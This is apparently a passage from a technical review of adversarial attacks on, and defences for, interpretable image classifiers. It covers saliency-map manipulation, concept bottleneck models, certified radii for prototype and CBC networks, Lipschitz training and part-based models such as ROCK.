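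Many of the images that passed the capsule detector had begun to look like the target class. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) had already noticed this in *DARCCC* with an earlier version of the method. An attacker can make a 4 match the picture that the capsule for 9 draws either by changing the 4 to look more like a 9 or by finding values that make the capsule draw something like the original 4. The second way seems difficult in a capsule network, because the capsules for wrong classes usually redraw clean images badly. It must be easier in the convolutional networks, where images that passed rarely resembled the target.

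The adaptive attack on the capsule network also succeeded more often between similar-looking classes, such as a shirt and a T-shirt, than between dissimilar ones, such as a bag and a sweater. Qin and colleagues argue that an image that now looks like the target class is no longer adversarial, so a detector is arguably right to accept it. This is reasonable for a 4 that a person would also call a 9. But their supporting evidence is a set of randomly chosen examples, so it is hard to tell how many of the undetected SVHN images a person would also misread.

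### A wrong label with a chosen saliency map

The most common explanation for an ordinary classifier is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the answer. An ordinary PGD attack often changes this map visibly, so it could serve as a warning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker can control the map as well. They used PGD to minimise

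(error for the chosen wrong label) + λ · (difference from the chosen map),

with the perturbation kept within a fixed limit. The number λ sets how much the map matters relative to the label.

They attacked two ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs each, pairing each network with four methods of producing maps. The attacks produced the chosen label in 96% to 100% of cases, about as often as PGD alone, while the maps stayed close to those of the clean photographs. The attacker could also choose a map unrelated to either class, such as a bright patch in a random place. For a method called class activation mapping, the average difference from the chosen map was 0.04, compared with 0.50 from the clean one. Maps based directly on gradients were harder to control, with differences of 0.10 and 0.16.

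Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the classifier and the explainer are partly independent. Each method of producing maps captures only some of what the network does, which leaves the attacker free to change the rest. In support, they found that images tuned to look normal under one method usually looked about as abnormal under another as ordinary PGD images did. Combining several methods might therefore help, but an attacker could optimize against all of them. In feature squeezing, a similar adjustment cut the share of images that one smoothing test caught from 99.0% to 3.4% for one version of the attack.

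They also proved that the two cannot be fully independent for one kind of map. Integrated gradients gives each pixel a share of the difference in the network's output between two images, and the shares add up to the whole difference. If the clean photograph is one of the images and the attacked one is the other, then

rise in the wrong class's probability = Σ_i m_i ≤ Σ_i |m_i|,

where m_i is the share of pixel i. An attack that raises the probability by 0.9 must therefore leave shares that add up to at least 0.9 in total size. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so the average share could be as low as 0.00002, which nobody would see. A detector could not compute these shares anyway, because it does not have the clean photograph.

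### A trace that may look ordinary

Built-in components leave the attacker less freedom than a saliency map. In a CBC or a strict concept bottleneck model, the class depends only on the component vector, the list of all detection probabilities or attribute scores. If d(x) is this vector and g is the classification head, the predicted class is g(d(x)). The head always gives the same answer for the same vector, so

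g(d(x + δ)) ≠ g(d(x)) implies d(x + δ) ≠ d(x).

An attack that changes the class must also change the components. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) leaves open whether the gap between predictions and explanations also exists in self-explaining models. This argument shows that it does not exist for the component vector itself. A gap can still exist between the vector and what a user believes it represents, as the car headlights and JPEG artefacts showed.

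For a head that adds up weighted components, the smallest trace an attack can leave has an L2 size equal to the margin between the two classes divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. In the toy network for 4s and 9s, this size is 0.5, the change in the top-stroke detection at which the label flips.

When there are many components, an attack may leave only a faint trace in their scores. Sridhar trained a concept bottleneck model with 312 attributes on 15 bird species and found that an average change of about 0.46 was enough to alter the class. Spread evenly, that is 0.026 per attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person comparing the two lists of scores by eye would probably miss.

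A larger trace can also escape detection, because a detector receives only the vector after the attack and cannot compare it with the original. If an attack on the toy network raises the top stroke all the way to 1, the corner and the top stroke are both fully detected, exactly as in a clean 9. A detector that uses only these two components therefore could not find the change.

The cases so far suggest that a small perturbation can often produce such an ordinary vector, though this depends on the feature extractor. In Gulshad and colleagues' attribute study, the attributes of attacked bird images came to match those of the wrong species, and Sinha and colleagues could add or remove chosen attributes almost at will. Sridhar argues that attacks on attributes are harder to detect than ordinary ones because the result looks plausible, but does not test this on a detector.

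### Two high scores at once

The class scores in a CBC don't have to sum to 1, so two classes can score high at once. This could be a warning sign of an attack, as with the attacked 4 that fitted both classes. The toy network shows how far an attack can raise the top-stroke detection before this sign disappears.

| Top-stroke detection | Score for 4 | Score for 9 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4 |
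| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9 |

Suppose a detector flags any image whose second-best score is above 0.65. It catches the attack when the top stroke's detection is at 0.6 but misses it at 0.8. The rule still helps, because the attacker now has to push that detection past 0.7 instead of 0.5. But raising it also lowers the score for 4, so an attacker who keeps raising it removes the warning without planning to.

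The evidence for this sign is weak because it comes from a single image, the attacked 4, and the boundary attack that made it always stops near a tie. Carlini's images are evidence against it, since he made them so that the classifier would have high confidence in the wrong class. He notes that this simple approach has often defeated detectors. Clean images can also show the sign, especially when two classes share most of their parts.

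A fair test would set the threshold on clean digits, for example to flag 5% of them, and then run PGD with a loss that favors a high score for the wrong class and low scores for all others. It would measure the share of digits that are both misclassified and unflagged after the attack, as in the capsule experiments.

### A second network as a witness

If an attacked component vector can look ordinary, a detector has to compare it with something outside the classifier. A person could check whether the parts are actually in the picture. This works for digits and traffic signs, but Vadillo and colleagues point out that in difficult tasks, such as medical diagnosis, a convincing explanation may persuade an expert that a wrong answer is right. An attacker could also make the model confirm a mistake that a doctor had already made.

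Recent detectors use another network for the comparison. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun et al., 2025) presents ConceptLens, which uses a large model trained to match images with text. The model receives the image and a sentence containing the classifier's answer, such as "this is an image of a bird". ConceptLens measures how well the two match, how strongly the image supports individual words, and where in the image those words apply. An anomaly detector fitted to these measurements then flags unusual combinations.

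On CIFAR-10, with 500 successful attacks of each kind, ConceptLens had a false-alarm rate of at most 1.5%, far below AmI's. The table compares ConceptLens with DNN-GP, a recent detector that also uses learned concepts but needs the full training set.

| Attack | ConceptLens | DNN-GP |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 93% | 100% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Three changed pixels | 90% | 92.5% |
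| Carlini-Wagner | 66% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 52.5% | 99.8% |

ConceptLens misses nearly half of the images produced by DeepFool, which, like Carlini-Wagner, looks for a very small perturbation. This suggests that ConceptLens responds largely to the noise itself rather than to a mismatch between the picture and its label. An aeroplane labelled "bird" is equally wrong whatever the size of the perturbation, and the mismatch should be easier to detect when the picture is almost untouched. One could test this by giving ConceptLens clean images with deliberately wrong labels and counting how many it flags.

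Chang and colleagues also use ConceptLens to explain attacks. When FGSM made the classifier label aeroplanes as birds, the measurements for "body" and "sky" shifted much more than the one for "airplane", and they conclude that the classifier depends heavily on those two concepts. But the concepts belong to the second network, so the shifts show how the perturbation affects that network. The classifier under attack may have failed for a different reason.

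They argue that adaptive attacks on ConceptLens would be very unlikely to succeed or would require too much computation. The detection rates in the table come from standard attacks on the classifier alone, the kind of test that AmI also passed. An attacker who knows both networks could add the second network's measurements to the PGD loss, much as Zhang and colleagues added a saliency map.

The two-scores rule and ConceptLens might work better together, since each seems to catch attacks that the other misses. Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation tend to stop close to a tie, where a CBC would show two high scores. ConceptLens often misses these attacks. Pushing an image further into the wrong class removes the tie but usually takes a larger perturbation, which ConceptLens detects more reliably. An adaptive attack would have to find a perturbation within the limit that avoids both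 signs, and counting the images for which one exists would measure how well the combination works.

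## Making component classifiers harder to fool

Components might help a classifier label an attacked image correctly, as well as detect the attack. If a class score depends on distances to a few stored patterns, simple geometry limits how much a small perturbation can change the score. This limit holds when the classifier compares pixels. However, the more accurate component classifiers compare the outputs of a deep feature extractor, and for them the limit holds only if something also restricts how much a small perturbation can change those outputs.

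### A safe radius from two distances

The simplest prototype classifier stores at least one example per class and gives each image the label of the nearest one. Let d⁺ be the distance from an image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of size ε can raise d⁺ by at most ε and lower d⁻ by at most ε. The label therefore cannot change as long as

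ε < (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2.

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If d⁺ is 3 and d⁻ is 5, no perturbation smaller than 1 can change the answer, whatever attack produced it. Generalized Learning Vector Quantization (GLVQ), a method from the 1990s, trains prototypes in a way that tends to widen the gap between d⁺ and d⁻. Computing the radius takes almost no time. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that certifying an entire test set takes about as long as certifying one CIFAR-10 image with randomized smoothing, a certification method for ordinary networks.

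The certified distance is never larger than the image's true distance to the decision boundary, but it can be smaller. For example, if two prototypes are at (0, 0) and (8, 0) and an image is at (3, 4), the decision boundary is the vertical line at x = 4, which is 1 away from the image. The distances to the prototypes are 5 and about 6.4, so the formula certifies only about 0.7. It would be exact if the image lay directly between the prototypes, but real images rarely do.

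### The bound for a CBC

Saralajew and colleagues proved a similar bound for their revised CBC, which scores a class by a weighted sum of present and absent components. The bound applies when detection falls off exponentially with distance,

d_k(x) = exp(−‖x − κ_k‖ / σ_k),

where the temperature σ_k sets how quickly the detection of component k fades. A perturbation of size ε changes every distance by at most ε. It therefore multiplies each detection by a factor between e^(−ε/σ) and e^(ε/σ), where σ is the smallest temperature in the network.

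The lead of the correct class y over a wrong class c splits into three parts. As before, b_k is the weight of component k for a class, and r_k is the probability that the component must be present.

- G = Σ_k d_k(x) · [b_y,k · r_y,k + b_c,k · (1 − r_c,k)] adds up the detections that help y.
- H = Σ_k d_k(x) · [b_y,k · (1 − r_y,k) + b_c,k · r_c,k] adds up the detections that hurt y.
- B = Σ_k [b_y,k · (1 − r_y,k) − b_c,k · (1 − r_c,k)] is a constant that compares how much weight the two classes put on absent components.

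The lead on the clean image is G − H + B. In the worst case, the perturbation shrinks everything in G and enlarges everything in H, which leaves G · e^(−ε/σ) − H · e^(ε/σ) + B. Setting this to zero gives the certified radius

ε = σ · ln[(B + √(B² + 4GH)) / (2H)],

computed for whichever wrong class makes it smallest. The radius thus depends on the helpful and harmful detections, the weight on absences, and the smallest temperature.

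In the toy network for 4s and 9s, suppose a clean 4 has its corner detected at 0.9 and its top stroke at 0.1. Then G is 0.45, H is 0.55, B is 0.5, and the lead is 0.4, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.38σ. But the label flips only when the top-stroke detection reaches 0.5, five times its current value. That takes a perturbation of at least σ · ln 5, or 1.61σ, so the certified radius could be more than four times as large.

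The corner causes the shortfall, even though it cannot affect the lead, because the proof bounds the two class scores separately. This allows for an attacker who makes the corner fainter when the network scores the 4 and clearer when it scores the 9, which no single image can do. One could instead compute each component's net effect on the lead before applying the bound, using the same weight differences that divide a lost margin among components. In this example, that would certify the full 1.61σ.

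### Attacked and certified accuracy on MNIST

Saralajew and colleagues also used AutoAttack on their small MNIST networks, which compare the whole image directly with 20 components. AutoAttack is a standard combination of three gradient-based attacks and one that needs only the model's outputs. It is a demanding test. Khan and colleagues note that when its inventors ran it on 49 published defences, they measured lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 30 percentage points in eight.

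The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 1. Within that limit, an attacker could shift every pixel of a digit by about 0.036 or turn a single pixel from black to white.

| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Revised CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Revised CBC, robust training | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Revised CBC, tangent distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

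The true adversarial accuracy lies between the last two columns, since a better attack might succeed on more digits, and many digits that the proof does not cover may still be safe. Saralajew and colleagues think AutoAttack comes close to the truth for classifiers of this kind. If so, most of the gap consists of digits that are safe but that the proof does not cover.

Their other experiments support this. The networks in the table use squared distances, which weaken the bound. The radius becomes

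−β/3 + √(β²/9 + δ),

where δ is the earlier bound computed with a third of the temperature, and β is the distance from the image to the farthest component. If δ is 5, the radius is 1.12 when β is 5 but only 0.68 when β is 10. A distant component can therefore shrink the certificate even if it has no influence on the answer.

With ordinary distances, the plain CBC's certified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 23.8%. When all components also shared one temperature, it reached 36.0%, above GLVQ. Sharing a temperature probably helps because the proof applies the smallest temperature to every component, so a single very low value weakens the bound. This network was slightly less accurate than the one in the table, both on clean digits (82.6%) and under attack (61.5%), so its certificate improved because its design suited the proof better.

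The robust training in the third row uses the bound as the loss. It raised certified accuracy to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 62.8%. With ordinary distances and separate temperatures, it raised certified accuracy from 23.8% to 35.0% and accuracy under attack from 54.6% to 61.3%. With a shared temperature, neither changed by more than a percentage point. The loss may therefore mainly correct badly chosen temperatures.

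The network in the last row resisted attacks best but has no certificate. The proof needs another conservative step to bound the tangent distance, a measure that tolerates small distortions.

The most useful baseline for judging whether component reasoning helps is a radial basis function network, which uses the same kind of detections but puts unrestricted weights on them. It scored 92.2% on clean digits and 61.9% under attack. The CBC was about 5 points less accurate on clean digits and about 6 points more accurate under attack. The two networks also had different training losses, so the head may not account for all of the improvement.

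Nobody knows why these networks resist attacks without special training. Even if the margin loss enforces a large lead, that lead doesn't necessarily keep an image far from the boundary. Saralajew and colleagues tested the connection by training 1,000 models that all solved a simple artificial task perfectly. Ranking the models by average lead gave a different order from ranking them by robustness. They also found individual images with a large lead and a small safe radius.

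### How a feature extractor breaks the guarantee

When a feature extractor comes before the components, all these distances are measured in latent space. A guarantee against latent changes smaller than 0.5 does not protect an image if a barely visible perturbation moves its latent representation by 5. Attacks by Mikriukov and colleagues caused similarly large changes in ImageNet networks, turning activations in the last layers by almost 80 degrees. The deep version of the revised CBC also does not use the exponential detection function that the proof requires, so the bound does not directly cover even its latent space.

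Khan and colleagues state what is missing as a composition theorem. An extractor f has a local Lipschitz constant L around an image x if, for every other image x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

so that it never stretches a distance from x by more than a factor of L. If the classification head is safe within a radius e around f(x), the whole classifier is safe within e/L around x. With a latent radius of 0.5 and a constant of 10, the radius in the image is 0.05. The proof takes one line. Any image within 0.05 of x lands within 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of f(x), where the head gives the same answer.

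Khan and colleagues call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it shows that training has to keep classes far apart in latent space while preventing small changes to an image from moving it far in that space. Making L small is not enough. Dividing all the latent numbers by 10 lowers L from 10 to 1, but it also shrinks every latent distance, so e falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the radius in the image stays at 0.05.

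One could also certify robustness to perturbations that are small by a perceptual metric. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein that measures similarity with one such metric, LPIPS, and reached 80.3% clean and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. But LPIPS relies on a deep network, so a perturbation that barely changes the pixels could still be large by that metric and fall outside the certificate.

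### Training on random neighbours

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is intractable even with two layers, so Khan and colleagues encourage a low one during training. They add random noise to each training image to create a neighbour. The loss includes a penalty whenever the distance between the extractor's outputs for the two images exceeds the distance between the images multiplied by a set factor, for which they use 0.032. This needs only one extra pass through the network, whereas adversarial training has to run an attack on every image.

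They trained small convolutional extractors with and without the penalty, froze them, and put three heads on each: a standard linear layer, a support vector machine (SVM, a linear classifier trained to separate classes by a wide margin) and GLVQ. The GLVQ head had one prototype per class, which was a whole image passed through the extractor, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with parts.

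The clearest gain was on MNIST, where GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.20, while every model without the penalty fell to almost zero. The table shows GLVQ's results on all three datasets. Imagenette contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, here at 64 by 64 pixels. The attack size is the average L2 change the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to change the label.

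| Dataset | Clean: no penalty | Clean: penalty | Attack size: no penalty | Attack size: penalty | Neighbours stretched too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 | 55% |

On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust of the six models under FGSM and PGD, but the penalty made no difference against the Carlini-Wagner attack. On Imagenette, GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust under FGSM at all but the smallest perturbation limits, though its accuracy fell to 10.8% at the largest limit, about 0.067. The SVM with the penalty did better under PGD on Imagenette.

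The last column shows why these results are not a certificate. The theorem requires that the extractor never stretch a distance by more than L, but even with the penalty, 25% to 95% of the sampled neighbours exceeded the target. Making the penalty ten times stronger on Imagenette lowered the violation rate from 55% to 13%, but clean accuracy fell from 66% to 31%.

Even zero violations would prove little, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. For example, an extractor might stretch one direction in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images by a factor of 10 and ignore all the others. A random perturbation has only a small component in that direction, so sampling would typically give a constant of about 10/√784, or 0.36, even though an attacker who follows the gradient would find the 10. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their results as empirical.

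The experiment is more informative about the heads, because all three used the same frozen extractor. On MNIST without the penalty, the average attack size needed to fool GLVQ was 1.57, compared with 0.91 for either linear head. Fooling GLVQ also took clearly larger attacks on the other two datasets. Khan and colleagues conclude that the head mattered more than the penalty. These results are good evidence that comparing an image with prototypes can add some robustness even when the extractor is unprotected. They also reveal a gap in the paper's theory, which predicts that the SVM should benefit from the penalty about as much as GLVQ, because the SVM did not benefit that much in the experiment.

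All six models may look more robust than they are, because Khan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack and gave PGD only one random start. They also report that in early experiments they mistakenly let the attack follow the gradient of the full training loss, including the penalty. The penalty weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

They suggest that on MNIST the best model changes its answer only when a person might also struggle to read the digit. That seems too generous, because the model got almost half the digits wrong at a perturbation of 0.20, which can turn a black background dark grey and a white stroke light grey but leaves most digits easy to read.

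### Classifiers trained on labelled parts

Another approach is to teach the network where the parts are. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROCK, a method based on Biederman's theory. ROCK first labels each pixel of an image as background or as a part such as "bird head" or "bird torso", and keeps only the largest connected patch for each part. It then checks human-written rules about which parts should touch, such as that a bird's torso joins its head and its legs. When a rule is satisfied, ROCK adds the network's confidence at every pixel of the two parts to the score for that object class, giving more weight to rules that hold more often in the training images.

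Li and colleagues trained ROCK on photographs with outlined parts and compared it with a ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. On Pascal-Part-C, which has ten classes, ROCK kept 23.3% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 1/255, while the ResNet-50 kept 2.9%. Their clean accuracy was almost the same (80.7% and 80.0%). On PartImageNet-C, which has 125 classes, ROCK kept 9.2% at the same limit and the ResNet-50 kept 3.5%. The relative gains are large, but the attacks were very weak because the limit was an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. At 2/255, ROCK's accuracy on the ten classes fell to 5.7%.

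ROCK's rules make it hard to attack properly because they check whether two parts touch. This yes-or-no check has no gradient to follow, so standard PGD does not work on the complete model. Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to get around this. Four corrupt the part labels, for instance by making the model label everything as background, and the fifth ignores the yes-or-no check and attacks the rest of the score. For each setting, they reported the attack that produced the lowest average accuracy. An attacker could instead try all five on each image and keep whichever worked, which might lower the accuracy further.

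They also ran attacks that need no gradients, and these succeeded less often than the adaptive ones. At 2/255 on Pascal-Part-C, ROCK kept 46.1% accuracy under one gradient-free attack and 8.6% under the best adaptive one. This is reassuring, because a higher success rate without gradients would suggest that the gradients were misleading. However, the gradient-free attack was limited to 5,000 search steps per image.

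A further experiment removed parts of the design one at a time. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

| Model | Pascal-Part-C, 1/255 | PartImageNet-C, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network, class labels only | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Labels pixels by whole object | 14.4% | 24.9% |
| Labels pixels by part, no rules | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| Full ROCK | 28.2% | 31.3% |

On Pascal-Part-C, the largest single gain comes from labelling pixels, even without naming parts. A network that must give the right label all over an object has to use evidence from many places, and this may protect it whether or not the labels name parts. Part labels add another 5 points. The rules add almost 9, but they include the step that is hardest to attack, so their gain is the most likely to shrink under a better attack.

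Adversarial training still provides most of the robustness at realistic perturbation limits. With the strongest version tested, a ResNet-50 reached 26.3% accuracy on Pascal-Part-C under AutoAttack at 8/255, and ROCK reached 31.7%. On PartImageNet-C, the figures were 11.5% and 17.3%. Using parts therefore added between 5 and 6 points to adversarial training alone.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) revisit these results in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, which has the same lead author. They warn that ROCK's step without a gradient could have made it seem more robust than it is. They also describe a similar 2022 design by Sitawarin and colleagues, in which a very small classifier makes the decision from the labelled parts. That group classified only 11 broad categories, and Li and colleagues consider both designs unproven beyond small datasets well suited to part-based classification.

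To test the idea on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers had annotators outline the parts in 100 photographs per class, which took about 8,000 hours. A network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the remaining training images. The new classifier learns from the part labels through extra layers that add no computation when the finished model runs. Combined with adversarial training, it was more robust than strong adversarially trained baselines, including against kinds of attack not used in training.

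The robustness in this result does not come with an explanation of the model's answers. The parts shape what the network learns, but the finished model does not base its answer on a list of detected parts, so there is no list to compare before and after an attack. The annotations also show that some objects are harder to divide into parts than others. Flatworms, for example, have no obvious parts, so the annotators outlined the whole animal as one part. About 46% of the images have only one or two outlined parts.

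### Interpretable filters that were easier to fool

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, found the opposite effect. They changed how ordinary convolutional networks are trained so that each filter in a late layer would respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a bird's head. The method needs no part labels. It adds a loss that favors filters with a single peak of activity on images of their own class and none on images of other classes, and a mask that suppresses activity far from the peak. The resulting filters marked the same part much more consistently.

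They then used one of the earliest attacks against networks that distinguish birds from random images, and measured the average distortion needed to change a network's answer.

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.00302 | 0.00243 |
| VGG-S | 0.00305 | 0.00266 |
| VGG-16 | 0.00293 | 0.00280 |

The interpretable version was easier to fool in all three cases, by between 4% and 20%. These gaps are small compared with the spread of about 0.0012 to 0.0015 around each average, so the interpretable version was probably harder to fool on many images. Because the test used one old attack and only two classes, it is weak evidence that interpretable filters reduce robustness, but better evidence that they don't provide it by themselves.

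Zhang and colleagues think their networks were easier to fool because they used only object parts and ignored textures. The ROCK paper gives almost the same reason for why ROCK was harder to fool. Its further tests suggested that ROCK relied more on shape, and it links the weakness of ordinary networks partly to their reliance on texture. Neither experiment changed the use of texture while keeping everything else fixed.

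How widely a classifier spreads its evidence may help explain how hard it is to fool. ROCK adds up confidence over every pixel of the matching parts, so an attacker has to disturb large areas. The interpretable networks use a mask that keeps only the area around one peak per filter. Suppose a class score is the average of a detector's output at 20 positions, all at 0.9, and the label changes when the score drops below 0.5. Setting the output at one position to zero lowers the average only to 0.855. If the score instead uses only the highest peak and the part appears in one place, setting the output there to zero is enough to change the label. Textures repeat across an object, so a network that ignores them may lose this redundancy.

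Spreading the evidence across many detections does not guarantee robustness either. In the second attack on the handwritten 4, faint noise over the whole background weakened many detections at once. The classifiers also differ in their supervision. Training with part labels penalises a detector that responds in the wrong place, whereas the loss in the interpretable networks lets a detector learn any pattern that gives one clean peak, even a fragile one.

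An experiment could separate these explanations by training three versions of the same extractor, one with class labels alone, one with the single-peak loss and one with part labels. Each version would be tested with a head that uses the highest peak and a head that averages over positions. If the averaging head did better under AutoAttack with all three extractors, the spread of the evidence would be the likely cause. If the extractor trained on part labels did better with both heads, the part labels would matter more.
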